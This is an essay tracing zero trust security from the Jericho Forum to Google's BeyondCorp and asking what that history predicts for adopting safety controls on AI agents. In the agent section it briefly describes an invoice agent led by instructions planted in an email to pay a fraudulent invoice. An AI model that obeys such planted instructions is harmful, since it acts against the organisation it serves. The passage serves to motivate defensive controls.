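# How zero trust security spread, and what its history predicts for AI agent safety controls

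## Network perimeters, zero trust and the study of how practices spread

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which an organisation trusts no user or device merely because of its place on the network. Every request to open a file or run an application has to pass a check, whether it comes from headquarters or a hotel room. Under the older perimeter model, organisations guard the boundary of their network and trust the users and devices inside it. The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, publicised the case against the perimeter in 2004, and in 2022 the US government required its agencies to adopt zero trust. Organisations now face a comparable choice about AI agents, programs that act inside their systems with little supervision. Whether the history of zero trust is a guide to what they will do depends partly on how the technology works and partly on how organisations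 take up new practices, which sociologists have studied for decades.

### The perimeter model

An employee in a finance department works from home and needs a spreadsheet from the company's file server. She opens a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection between her laptop and the company's internal network, and types her password. Once the VPN gateway accepts it, the company's systems treat her laptop much like a machine in the office. She finds the file server and opens the spreadsheet.

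*Zero Trust Architecture* (Gambo and Almulhem, 2025) lists the other tools that usually guard this boundary: firewalls filter traffic by its source, destination and type; intrusion detection systems raise alarms about suspicious traffic; and intrusion prevention systems can also block it. This whole approach assumes that threats come mainly from outside.

Now suppose that an intruder has tricked the employee into typing her password on a fake login page. The intruder uses it to connect to the VPN, and the gateway accepts it as before. The intruder can then reach the file server, the payroll system and perhaps an old test machine that nobody has updated in years. Gambo and Almulhem describe how attackers who control a weak machine or a minor account typically try to gain higher privileges and infect one system after another until they reach the one they want. Security specialists call this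 lateral movement.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard description of the alternative. It counts lateral movement among the biggest challenges for federal agencies. According to the paper, perimeter firewalls help to block attackers on the internet, but they do much less against someone already inside and nothing to protect staff and cloud services outside. The paper compares the arrangement to an airport, in which passengers pass one security checkpoint and then move around a boarding area where everyone is presumed safe. It calls the boarding area an implicit trust zone, and under the perimeter model a company network can be one very large zone of this kind.

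### The same request under zero trust

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that defenders regard as compromised. Least privilege means giving a person, program or agent only the access its task needs. For example, an analyst who has to read a budget gets permission to read it but not to delete it.

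Their design has a policy enforcement point, which sits between the user and the resource and opens or closes the connection. Behind it, a policy engine applies the organisation's rules to the request, and a policy administrator carries out the result. The finance employee's request then runs roughly as follows:

1. She asks for the finance application. The enforcement point holds the connection while she proves her identity, with her password and a second factor such as a code on her phone.
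2. The system examines her laptop: whether the company manages it, which software versions it runs, which credentials it carries. A genuine employee on an unknown or outdated machine can fail at this step.
3. The policy engine weighs both results together with the circumstances. The criteria in NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) include her role, her location, the sensitivity of the resource and the consistency of her behaviour. The engine grants or refuses the request and logs the decision.
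4. After a grant, the policy administrator issues a credential for this session, and the enforcement point opens a path to the finance application alone. The personnel database would need a decision of its own. Monitoring continues, and unusual activity can trigger a fresh login or end the session.

The intruder with the stolen password now also needs the second factor and a computer that passes the device check. An intruder who gets past both reaches only the finance application and has to start again for anything else. The design mainly limits how much an intruder can reach with one theft. That is still a breach, and a serious one if the finance application can make payments. Rose and colleagues write of reducing uncertainty about access decisions, which they say nobody can eliminate.

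Their text also leaves adopters considerable room. They describe zero trust as a set of guiding principles rather than a single architecture. They call their seven tenets an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach, and they expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter security. Even the check before each session could mean that the user logged in "sometime recently". This is sensible engineering advice, since nobody can rebuild a large network all at once. It also means that no particular installation marks when an organisation has adopted zero trust, so two people counting adopters can arrive at very different numbers.

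### AI agents inside the network

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal with limited human supervision. A finance department might use one to handle invoices. The agent reads incoming email, looks up the supplier in a database, compares the amount with the order and schedules the payment. To do this, it needs its own account or the use of someone else's, with permissions in several systems. If a company gives it all of an employee's permissions because that is the quickest way to get it running, any error or manipulation can spread as far as those permissions extend, just as an intruder with a VPN password can reach everything that password gives access to.

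Zero trust already covers part of AI agent safety. Rose and colleagues use "subject" for whatever requests access, including applications and other non-human entities. An organisation can give an agent that processes invoices its own identity, restrict it to the supplier database and the payment system, and check each request.

An agent with permission to use a payment system can pass every check and still pay a fraudulent invoice, because it misread the order or because someone planted instructions in the email. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) therefore separates access control, which governs the data a program may reach, from what it calls action control. Action control applies at the moment of action and governs the inferences a program may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. The field has not settled on these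 terms, but the distinction is useful. Agent safety controls are the measures that limit, record or stop what an agent does. A zero trust programme would supply some of them, such as a separate identity and narrow permissions, but not others, such as human approval before a payment above a certain size. Agent safety controls therefore resemble zero trust most closely in setting permissions, and less in judging whether a permitted action is the right one.

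### How practices spread

Good ideas do not spread automatically, in security or elsewhere. Everett Rogers, a sociologist of communication, spent his career studying how they spread. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) defines diffusion as the process by which an innovation passes through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. His best-known cautionary example is the slow adoption of citrus fruit to prevent scurvy. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave sailors on one of his four ships lemon juice every day, and they stayed healthy. On the other three ships, 110 of 278 men had died by the middle of the voyage. James Lind, a navy physician, confirmed the effect of citrus fruit in 1747, but the British Navy did not adopt it until 1795. Rogers attributes the delay to rival remedies that had their own champions and to Lind's modest standing in naval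 medicine. He notes that the same navy readily accepted new ships and guns.

To explain why some innovations spread faster than others, Rogers starts with how an innovation looks to potential adopters. Murcott, in *Attributes of Innovations and Their Rate of Adoption*, lists the five attributes he uses: relative advantage over what came before, compatibility with existing habits and values, complexity, the chance to try it out, and observable results. Security measures do badly on the last, because when one works, the breach doesn't happen. Rogers (2002) argues in *Diffusion of preventive innovations* that preventive measures spread slowly partly because people adopt them now to avoid an unwanted event later, so the reward is delayed. According to *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010), burglar alarms and flood insurance have the same problem. Murcott's list also distinguishes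 decisions that each adopter makes alone (optional), that a group makes together (collective), and that someone in power makes for the rest (authority). Adopting zero trust is an optional decision for a company that buys the software on its own initiative, but it was an authority decision for the US agencies.

Organisations also take up practices because other organisations have them. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, argue that organisations in the same field grow alike through coercive, mimetic and normative pressures. Coercive pressure comes from a state or a powerful customer, such as one that buys only from certified suppliers. Mimetic pressure arises from uncertainty, when managers who do not know what works copy a peer who seems successful. Normative pressure comes largely from the professions, whose members share a training and carry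 its ideas from employer to employer. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of DiMaggio and Powell's cases, that of WNET, a New York public television station under severe budget cuts. The station depended on government money and had critics in Washington to placate. Consultants recommended a more top-down structure to make it seem modern, and it came to resemble other broadcasters.

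The evidence for this theory is more mixed than its reputation suggests. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, review the research and find support for each of the three pressures as a cause of spread. It is much less clear whether organisations become alike, because researchers have measured similarity in so many ways. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found that British public organisations largely complied with outside pressure but converged much less on a common practice. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, also points out that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed that convergence matters more than divergence. The British result is the most relevant to security, because a hundred agencies can all comply with a zero trust requirement and still run quite different controls.

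An organisation can adopt a practice on paper and carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that many formal structures exist because society regards them as proper, and that having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they work. No Smoking rules, one of their examples, protect an organisation from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces them. When such a structure interferes with daily work, organisations tend to separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The policy remains official while people work by other rules, and managers keep inspection to a minimum because it would expose the difference. Meyer and Rowan write that outsiders often cooperate, with accrediting bodies and government agencies also accepting credentials at face value. In security, the difference between what an organisation says or plans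 and the controls running on its systems is called a deployment gap. Decoupling is one explanation for the gap and a shortage of money or staff is another, and the two can look identical from outside.

Meyer and Rowan do not regard all this as fraud, and they take no position on whether it does harm overall. They argue that efficiency matters more, and ceremony less, where outsiders can easily evaluate an organisation's output. Security is hard to evaluate in this way, since a network without a known breach may be well defended or merely lucky. Organisations that adopt a practice only on paper may still implement it later. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite Lauren Edelman's work on US employment equity law, in which organisations changed their structures first and their practice afterwards, even though they had considerable influence over what counted as compliance.

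### From one history to another

It is unclear which parts of one security shift's history can support a forecast about another. Murcott is optimistic in her notes on Rogers, where she says that researchers derived variables such as relative advantage from past cases and that others can use them to predict how fast future innovations will spread. *Understanding Diffusion of Innovations* offers some support, crediting Rogers with the finding that the five attributes explain between 49 and 87 percent of the differences in how new products catch on. But that figure describes products rather than security practices, and explaining adoption in hindsight is much easier than forecasting it.

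The dates in zero trust's history are the weakest basis for prediction. They can't be used to estimate how long a requirement for agent controls would take, because the eighteen years from the Jericho Forum's campaign to the US requirement are a single observation, and the timing depended on events that no advocate of zero trust had planned. Gambo and Almulhem link the surge of research on zero trust after 2020 partly to the pandemic, which sent employees home and exposed the weakness of the network perimeter.

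Mechanisms are a more promising basis for prediction, provided that the conditions behind them recur. If agent controls, like zero trust, prevent harms that nobody sees, the delayed reward should slow their adoption, as it does for other preventive measures. If agents fail often and visibly, the results of controlling them will be easier to observe, and adoption could be faster than it was for zero trust. A government order should produce formal adoption quickly in either case, but formal adoption would be weak evidence that the controls are actually running unless someone outside the organisation can inspect them. The history of zero trust alone cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, because they all changed over the same two decades. Other security practices spread under different conditions, so comparing them with zero trust could help separate the effects of each condition.

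## How security chiefs argued against the perimeter, 2001 to 2013

Doubts about the perimeter are almost as old as the firewall. In 1990 Bill Cheswick, who had set up the gateway between AT&T's private network and the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, described the result as a crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) traces the history from there, using the Jericho Forum's archives and interviews with four of its founders. It describes a 1994 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical design. Participants worried that firewalls gave a false sense of security and led people to neglect the machines behind them. They also understood that organisations bought firewalls because guarding one gateway was more practical than configuring a large number of computers securely.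 The security chiefs who attacked the perimeter ten years later argued that business had changed so much that this compromise, whose flaws were already known, no longer worked.

### From cash machines to the Jericho Forum

Jon Measham, a researcher at Royal Mail, the British postal company, coined the word "de-perimeterised" in a 2001 paper. He used cash machines as one example. A bank can protect the notes by heavily armouring the machine, but by the late 1990s some machines instead held canisters that sprayed the notes with ink if a thief broke in. The bank lost those notes too, but it earned far more from transactions across its network of machines, and lighter machines could stand in more convenient places. Measham concluded that defenders should work out what an asset is worth to its owner and to an attacker before deciding how to protect it. For computing, this meant putting protection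 around particular data and services instead of the whole network.

The paper greatly influenced a group of security chiefs, most of them based in Britain, who already met to share knowledge and question vendors. Howells writes in *World without frontiers* that they had discussed the idea since the summer of 2003. In January 2004 they founded the Jericho Forum at the Reading offices of The Open Group, a standards consortium, and named it after the biblical city whose walls fell. David Lacey of Royal Mail started and chaired the group. The other founders included Paul Simmonds of the chemicals company ICI, Paul Dorey of BP and John Meakin of Standard Chartered Bank. In *De-Perimeterisation*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference that July, Simmonds (2004) listed more than thirty participants, including Boeing, Airbus, HSBC, Goldman Sachs, Pfizer, the BBC and the UK Cabinet Office.

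The founders thought that vendors were building the wrong products because customers had never explained what they needed. Simmonds later recalled that they offered vendors a set of principles and told them that thirty global organisations with "whopping great budgets" would buy products that followed them. Vendors could join the Forum but had no vote, and they could not stand for its board until it loosened its rules in 2008. In early 2005 Simmonds told ComputerWire, in a report that Tech Monitor now hosts, that the group wanted to avoid vendor capture, in which sellers come to decide what a security idea means, and so would not promote anyone's products through a certification scheme. Lacey announced in iTnews' *Jericho finally sets out vision of open networks* that users had "seized the agenda from vendors". The decision against certification probably protected the idea for a while, but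 it also meant that outsiders could not tell whether a company had adopted it.

### Why the boundary no longer worked

The Forum based much of its case on its members' own networks. Simmonds recalled that AstraZeneca, one of his employers, had 137,000 active network addresses inside its perimeter and about 2,500 undocumented firewall rules. A security team in that position cannot be sure what its perimeter lets through.

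Business partners were one reason for the tangle. BP had 110,000 employees, and another 200,000 people worked in and around the company as contractors, partners and outsourced staff. Some of its competitors were also joint-venture partners. Dorey told Information Age that it was hard to draw a line between BP and other companies, whether by building or by network. For each joint venture, BP set up a separate shared network with firewalls on both sides. The setup took a long time, and a delayed oil project could cost millions of dollars a day.

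A second problem was that companies had to let email and web pages through their firewalls, and attackers used both to deliver malicious software. Software makers also wrapped other kinds of communication inside web traffic so that their products would work through firewalls. Encryption made the problem worse because firewalls could not inspect the contents of encrypted traffic.

Staff also carried laptops in and out of the building. Simmonds's example was Blaster, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that had hit a majority of global companies in 2003. One infected computer inside the network was enough to start an outbreak. He added, citing a British government survey, that around 30 percent of PCs had ineffective antivirus software at any given time.

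*Visioning White Paper* (Bleech, 2005), the Forum's first full statement of its aims, traced these problems to two assumptions behind existing security products: that an organisation owned and controlled the infrastructure it used, and that every individual belonged to some organisation. Outsourcing, shared networks and freelance work had undermined both. Protection therefore had to move to the devices, the protocols they use to communicate and eventually the data.

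Simmonds divided the move into four phases. First, companies would put some services and staff outside the perimeter, connected through the internet. Next, they would loosen the perimeter until it blocked only crude attacks, and rely on authentication and encrypted connections. In the third phase there would be no perimeter, and users could connect to a server only if they had rights to some of its data. The last phase would build protection into the data. In 2004, a file copied to another server took its permissions partly from its new location. In the last phase, it would stay encrypted and keep the same permissions wherever it went. Simmonds's timeline for the four phases ran from 2004 to 2008, and the white paper allowed three to five years for achieving the Forum's vision.

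The Forum used "deperimeterisation" for both the loss of the boundary and the response it proposed. Dorey remembered that when people asked how he intended to deperimeterise, he would tell them they were already doing it. His answer was effective rhetoric because it made the change seem inevitable. But a company can lose control of its boundary without protecting its data any better, and using one word for both meanings made it easy to count that loss as progress towards better protection.

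### The Commandments and the business case

In April 2006 the Forum published its Commandments, eleven principles (one more than planned) for security without a reliable boundary. Nick Bleech, who had by then moved from the consultancy KPMG to Rolls-Royce, wrote them. He told Condon, in *The engineer of change*, that the Forum wanted a statement it could easily put to senior managers.

The first is that protection should suit the asset at risk, and that an asset is generally easier to protect from close by. The fifth is that every device must be able to maintain its security policy on an untrusted network, so a laptop that is safe only behind the office firewall fails the requirement. The third, "Assume context at your peril", explains why so many systems failed it. Bleech's example was sending unencrypted passwords across a company network, which seemed harmless while everyone assumed the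 network was secure.

Several other commandments deal with trust between strangers. According to the Jericho Forum's text, people, processes and technology must declare their levels of trust before a transaction, and the level may vary with location, user role, and the type and risk of the transaction. Under the eighth commandment, a system should be able to rely on another organisation to authenticate that organisation's people, so that a supplier's engineer does not need a new account at every customer. Rolls-Royce was already using the SAML 2 standard for this. The ninth ties access to attributes of the data, such as its sensitivity. The tenth, which was added late, separates duties and limits administrators' privileges. Bleech was thinking of companies whose network administrators, outsourced through several layers of contracts, could reach personal data and perhaps bring down the whole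 organisation.

Much of this also appears in NIST's later zero trust design. However, the Commandments have no central policy engine and put more emphasis on devices and data that protect themselves. They also do not specify how many of the principles a company must follow, or how fully, to claim compliance.

A separate paper made the business case in January 2007, and Dubrawsky, a security adviser at Microsoft, summarised it for the company in *The “De-perimeterization” of Networks*. A company could connect its planning and ordering systems directly to those of its main partners. Contractors could reach the data they needed as if they were in the office, and remote sites could replace slow, expensive private lines with cheap internet connections. Simmonds had made a similar point in 2004 with the example of a new sales office. Under the traditional model, the company spends one to six months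 designing a network extension, negotiating with the local telephone company and installing encryption equipment. Without the perimeter, it rents an office with an internet connection and plugs in its computers within days.

This was a sensible way to sell the idea. According to Rogers, delayed rewards slow the spread of preventive measures, but managers can see a sales office open early. Many of the gains, however, depended on other companies. A direct connection between two ordering systems is useful only if both sides can authenticate each other's users, and the first company to invest had to spend money before its partners were ready. Bleech had already recognised in the white paper that collaborating companies would need common business cases and a fair division of security costs, but did not explain who would arrange them.

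### Firewalls, missing protocols and cost

Richard Bejtlich, a network security specialist, was an early critic. In *The Jericho Forum* (2005), a post on his TaoSecurity blog, he agreed that individual computers should be able to defend themselves, but he thought no organisation would abandon firewalls that had cost it hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also asked what would stop a worm in a company that had removed its barriers, and how individual machines would survive a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a target with traffic.

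Simmonds had used worms to argue for the opposite conclusion. Which conclusion is right depends on whether a company's machines can resist a worm unaided. If they can, the firewall adds little protection against it, but if they can't, removing the firewall exposes all of them at once. Simmonds's own figure for ineffective antivirus software suggests that most large companies in 2004 had machines that couldn't. The Forum largely conceded the point about flooding. Simmonds accepted that companies would still need something at the border to maintain the quality of service, and said that many might want to keep their data centre as a protected island.

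Other critics pointed out that firewalls were still useful. David Emm of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab told Howells that a gateway could stop many email worms by blocking certain types of attachment, and that it was easy to update in an emergency. Emm's employer sold security products, but customers had similar views. In Information Age's *Security*, Jason Creasey of the Information Security Forum, a large international user group, supported Jericho's aims but reported that most of the forum's members still saw a significant network boundary. He said the boundary had not disappeared and was "just more vulnerable".

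Simmonds replied that deperimeterisation added to defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, and that a flawed firewall added only complexity. In his 2004 slides, he had listed "simply removing your border security" among the things that deperimeterisation was not, and had also told companies to design systems that could operate without a firewall. Rich Mogull, a security analyst, insisted that the Forum had told companies to get rid of their firewalls in some of its original press releases. Bleech admitted that many users had understood the message this way and thought it was "baloney". The Forum was partly to blame for the confusion, and it spent years answering an objection to a proposal it said it had never made.

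The lack of secure protocols, which the Forum acknowledged, was a more serious obstacle. Faizel Lakhani of ConSentry Networks, a vendor of network access controls, told Howells that the problems were real but that standards take years and companies could not wait. BP's experience supports him. The company had to combine products from three vendors that worked poorly together, and still lacked a service for authenticating users between third parties. Bleech wanted software makers to adopt XACML, a common language for access rules, but by 2006 only a few had done so. In reply, Simmonds pointed to Walmart, which had required thousands of suppliers to use a single secure protocol for exchanging orders. That worked because one dominant customer could impose its choice. The Forum's members were large but bought separately, and none had that kind of power over the software industry.

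Each company would also have to bear the cost of changing the systems it already had. Olovsson and Bodley-Scott (2005), in *The Jericho Forum*, won the Forum's design competition with a network in which every system protects itself and a shared service handles authentication. Even in their design, old servers that nobody could modify would either lose some functions or need extra modules or hardware in front of them. The Forum answered that companies would save money on private networks and traditional security equipment, and Meakin expected to put that money to better use. The savings were plausible, but they would come only after companies had paid for the changes.

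Chris Hoff of Crossbeam Systems, another vendor, thought the idea was ordinary risk management under a long name. The problem, he told Howells, "needs to be solved, not renamed". Bleech accepted that some of the proposals were old ideas with new names. Lack of novelty is a weak objection, though, because the campaign was meant to get companies to act on what specialists already knew. The practical disagreement could also be small. In 2007 Scott Bradner, a columnist for Network World, told readers to keep their firewalls, stop relying on them exclusively and place some of them close to the servers. NIST later expected most organisations to run a similar mixture of perimeter and zero trust security.

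### Other origins

These ideas also had sources outside the Forum. The phrase "zero trust" goes back at least to 1994, when Stephen Marsh used it in a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling. Marsh wanted to let computer programs calculate how far to rely on one another, so he represented trust as a number, with negative values for distrust. The thesis was not about company networks, and Spencer and Pizio do not mention it among the Forum's influences.

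The US Department of Defense arrived at a similar design for military reasons. It wanted to join its many systems into one Global Information Grid, parts of which would run over links in hostile territory. Military engineers call encrypted data "black", and the department planned a "black core" in which data would stay encrypted from sender to recipient. An article that Information Security News circulated in July 2005 described the black core and identity management as parts of a National Security Agency roadmap, and said the whole data-sharing plan would take 15 to 20 years. The department's *GIG Architectural Vision* (2007) included the black core in the target design. Two years later, Defense One's *Building a protective black core for the Global Information Grid* (2009) reported that several technological and organisational problems still stood in the way of large-scale use.

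Spencer and Pizio suggest that this military precedent may have helped deperimeterisation take hold in the US government, but they offer no direct evidence of the link. Two very different organisations had to share data over networks they did not control, and both decided to protect the data itself. This shows that the idea did not depend on the Forum's particular members or their commercial interests.

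### The declaration of success

On 21 October 2013 the Forum held a celebration in London and announced that it would close on 1 November. Dobson and Hietala (2013), writing for The Open Group, declared its mission accomplished. They wrote that deperimeterisation was now an established "fact" that the entire industry understood and quoted, and that it had affected areas such as cloud computing and employees' use of their own devices.

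This holds up fairly well as a claim about ideas. NIST later credited the Forum with publicising the idea behind zero trust. *A UK cyber growth action plan* (2025), an independent report by the University of Bristol and Imperial College London that the UK government presented to Parliament, said the Forum had laid the foundations for zero trust. It also praised the Forum as an example of customers anticipating a need and acting together. The perimeter was also losing control of more and more traffic, as the Forum had predicted, though cloud services and mobile devices would have caused this without a campaign.

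Dobson and Hietala gave no figures for the controls that companies were running, and other evidence is thin. The best survey covers the Forum's own members, who joined because they already favoured the idea. Security Today's *Survey Reveals Growing Awareness of Need for De-Perimeterization Solutions* (2007) reported that nearly 60 percent of the security chiefs who belonged to the Forum replied, and that half of those, or about 30 percent of the membership, said they were implementing solutions. "Implementing" could mean anything from a pilot project to a rebuilt network. Respondents named tight budgets, a lack of products built to common standards and a lack of incentives as the main obstacles, much as the critics had.

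BP is the best-documented case. Dorey told Information Age that about 10,000 employees were "living on the Net", connecting directly to the internet and fetching software updates from vendors' websites. BP had chosen office-type workers who travelled often, because they would benefit most at the least risk. Its risk assessments found them better protected than colleagues on the corporate network, which is encouraging, but BP was assessing its own trial on a low-risk group. A news report that Bejtlich quoted in TaoSecurity's *Gartner vs Jericho Forum* (2006) gave a higher figure of 18,000 of 85,000 laptops. Forrester analysts were still using the same numbers in October 2007. Seltzer (2007), in *You Wouldnt Actually Turn Off Your Firewall, Would You?*, called them "incredible, if true" and wondered whether the laptops were just reaching the company's VPN through an ordinary internet connection.

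Even on the higher figure, BP had mainly completed the first of Simmonds's four phases for a minority of its staff. Most of its computers were still behind firewalls, and it was only investigating the kind of data-level protection he had put in the last phase. BP was among the most committed members, so probably few other companies were further ahead.

There seems to be no comparable survey from the Forum's last five years, but its publications suggest that much remained to be done. In 2008 it released a blueprint that, according to Information Age's *The Jericho Forum's demolition framework*, listed suitable technologies and practices but was far from a simple recipe. In *FireStarter*, a post about the Forum's new list of "nasty" questions for vendors, Rothman (2010) observed that the perimeter had changed but not disappeared. In 2011, as Network Computing's *Jericho Trumpets At Identity's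 Walls* reported, the Forum issued 14 further principles on identity and access, a subject its members had called critical four years earlier. The Forum closed at least three years after its timetable had run out. By then, the best-known company dismantling its trusted internal network was Google, which after a breach had started the project it later called BeyondCorp.

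## How breaches moved companies and governments to act

Google began to dismantle its trusted internal network after intruders broke into it, and histories of zero trust usually treat the break-in as the cause. The Jericho Forum, backed by some of the world's largest companies, had argued for much the same change for years, but few organisations had acted. Three breaches help test whether organisations change their security only after a disaster: the 2009 attack on Google and other companies, known as Operation Aurora; the theft of US government personnel records discovered in 2015; and the SolarWinds compromise of 2020.

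### How a triggering incident works

A triggering incident is a breach or failure that moves organisations or governments to adopt a practice that somebody has already proposed. Specialists have described a weakness and a remedy, but managers have put off paying for the remedy. When a breach exposes the weakness, someone who controls a budget asks what would have prevented the breach, and the specialists already have an answer. Preventive measures are usually hard to justify because people can't see the harm they prevent, and a breach makes that harm visible.

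A breach followed by a security decision is easy to find in hindsight, because large organisations suffer intrusions so often that almost any such decision comes soon after one. Before calling a breach the cause, one would want to know that the proposal was older than the breach, that the remedy fits what failed, and that the decision-makers had the breach in mind. One would also want to know that they wouldn't have made the same decision without it, which is much harder to establish.

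### Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack from China on its corporate systems, and it disclosed the attack four weeks later. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reported that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and also targeted at least twenty other large companies. According to CIO Dive, the intruders used deceptive messages and an undisclosed flaw in Internet Explorer, then gained wider access and looked through their victims' trade secrets.

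Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, later told a cybersecurity conference that the company had built high walls, but anyone who got past them had wide access inside (Walker, 2022). He described security at the time as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle", almost the same image that Cheswick had used for AT&T's gateway in 1990. The weakness was therefore old and well known, as the theory of triggering incidents requires.

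It is less clear whether Aurora caused Google's response, because the company has explained it differently over the years. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), the first public description of the new design, cites mobile staff, cloud services and the growing variety of devices, and never names Aurora. The closest it comes to mentioning the attack is a remark that Google's experience had shown faith in a safe internal network to be misplaced. In a retrospective on its security blog, Google (2019) wrote that the problems with the perimeter had become clear by 2011. It listed productivity ahead of security among its reasons and again left Aurora out. In a July 2022 speech, Walker presented BeyondCorp as a result of the attack. That October, *In Madrid, a pitch for “open security”* (Walker, 2022) went further, saying that "Aurora changed everything".

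Each version suited its audience. Walker was speaking to people worried about attacks by foreign states, and in Madrid he also mentioned Google's new documentary series, which covered Aurora. The earlier articles were for engineers, and a company might prefer to leave an embarrassing theft out of a technical paper. Both explanations are probably partly true. Even Walker said that Google had to redesign security for the cloud. Aurora may well have made the project urgent, while the way people worked shaped its design. BeyondCorp's stated mission was to let every employee work without a VPN, a goal that fits the needs of staff connecting from places like airports better than it fits a response to a break-in.

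Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies, was another of Aurora's targets. In *9 Years After*, Ellis (2019), who was Akamai's security chief at the time of the attack, calls it a primary driver for change. The intruders had taken over a domain administrator's account, which let them enter any system they wanted, although the data they were looking for did not exist. Akamai first responded by replacing these all-powerful accounts with narrow ones, so that it would take a series of failures to bring down the company. Over the following years, it moved away from passwords and limited employees to the applications they needed. Nine years after the attack, Akamai was still not finished, and it expected to throw out most of its work on authenticating devices to the office network.

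Two companies suffered the same attack and arrived at similar designs, which is better evidence of Aurora's influence than Google's speeches. But Aurora had many other targets. Walker said that other companies either had not discovered the attacks or did not want to disclose them, so nobody can count how many cleaned up their computers and kept relying on perimeter security.

### How Google built BeyondCorp

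To let staff work from any network, Google needed reliable records of its computers. Under BeyondCorp, only managed devices, which Google buys and administers, can open company applications. Each device carries a certificate, a cryptographic credential that identifies it. Google issues the certificate only if the device appears correctly in its inventory.

The inventory was a large project in its own right. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) reports that it combined more than 15 data sources and took in about three million changes a day. The sources often had no identifier in common. One system might list a laptop under its serial number, another under its hard drive's serial number and a third under its network card's address, and software had to work out that all three meant the same machine. Technicians swapped parts between machines during repairs, and people mistyped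 numbers. Errors in the records of a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of applications they needed.

A program used these records to assign each device to a trust tier, and each application required a minimum tier. A laptop missing minor updates might lose access to a few applications. One missing a critical security patch might reach only the services that could repair it, and a stolen laptop could reach nothing.

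Google linked its user and group databases to its HR processes, so the records changed when someone joined, changed roles or left. Employees logged in on a central page with a password and a second factor, and received a short-lived token.

Google then made its internal applications reachable from the public internet through a gateway called an access proxy. Ward and Beyer give the example of a source code review tool whose owner restricts it to engineers and devices with the highest level of trust. When an engineer opens the tool in a coffee shop, her laptop presents its certificate and the proxy sends her to the login page. The proxy then checks on every request that she belongs to the engineering group and that she and her laptop are still sufficiently trusted. She goes through the same steps at her desk in a Google building, because the office network now gives her little more than an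 internet connection. Most of these decisions cover a whole application. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), another Google paper, describes that boundary as too coarse for AI agents.

Google needed a second set of tools to move tens of thousands of people without interrupting their work. At first, an application was available on the old internal network, or through the VPN from outside. Google then let outside users reach it through the proxy while office staff kept their direct connection, and finally everyone used the proxy. Meanwhile, a simulator on employees' computers logged any traffic that the new network would have blocked. Google looked for devices on which more than 99.9 percent of traffic over 30 days would have passed. Once a device exceeded 99.99 percent, the simulator started blocking the rest, although users could turn the blocking off if they had to. After 30 days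 of successful blocking, the device was ready to move to the new network.

This caution slowed the migration. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google took years to make every device identify itself when it joined the network, and several more before it could use the inventory to assign each device to a network. Progress was much faster once the browser-based applications were behind the proxy, and an automatic process then moved more than half of all devices within a year. Google later switched to moving everyone at a site by default, except people whose jobs depended on incompatible software. BeyondCorp's share of technical support issues fell from 0.8 to 0.3 percent. The team also estimated that productivity gains easily exceeded the project's cost, but it called the estimate rough and gave no figures.

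*BeyondCorp and Long Tail Zero Trust*, a later article by the project's staff, describes the exceptions, which lasted longest. Some outside software could not present a certificate or used protocols that the proxy did not support. Google also left openings in the new network for printers, for SSH (a protocol for logging in to other computers remotely) and for the chat servers its engineers used in emergencies. Full-time employees could grant themselves an exception by choosing from a list of incompatible tasks. Once most people had moved, management lost interest, the remaining work was underfunded, and the team shut down the analysis it had used to find incompatible software. The number of people with exceptions grew, including some in sensitive areas such as financial operations and physical security.

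Osborn and colleagues wrote in 2016 that every exception had an owner and an expiry date, which the system enforced. The later article describes exceptions that lasted long past their planned dates, often with no obvious executive sponsor, and advises other companies to make theirs expire. Google had this deployment gap even though it had designed the system itself and wanted it to succeed, which suggests that less committed organisations will have larger gaps.

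During 2020 and 2021, Google moved many of the remaining users to its ordinary VPN. Its engineers considered this a compromise because a VPN still grants trust based on the network. They were still working on replacing the VPN when the article appeared. Counting from 2011, the change had taken at least ten years.

### What other companies lacked

Most of Google's heavily used applications already ran in a web browser when it began moving to zero trust, the result of a policy Peck and colleagues call "somewhat unique in the industry". A hospital or manufacturer that depends on twenty-year-old desktop programs would have to start with the kind of software that Google left until last. This gives reason to doubt Peck and colleagues' belief that an organisation of any size can apply Google's lessons if the right people support the effort.

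Google also wrote much of its own software, so it could make its internal systems report changes to the inventory immediately, whereas it had to query many outside products at intervals. When a program could not work with the proxy, Google's engineers built an encrypted tunnel for it. A Google employee quoted in CISO Platform's *Lessons from Our Zero Trust Journey* recalled years of hard work by many people who were "perhaps the best on the planet" at it. That praise may be inflated, but few companies could assign such a team to their internal network for a decade.

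Stable leadership may have been just as scarce. Google's leaders approved the project early and the team took care to renew their support, but the work stalled when their attention moved elsewhere. *Adopting a zero trust cyber model in government* (Chaffetz, 2016) cites Government Accountability Office figures showing that the average chief information officer in US government agencies stayed for only two years. An official who started a similar project would usually have left before the first stage was finished. Federal agencies also spent more than three quarters of their $89 billion technology budget on operating and maintaining old systems.

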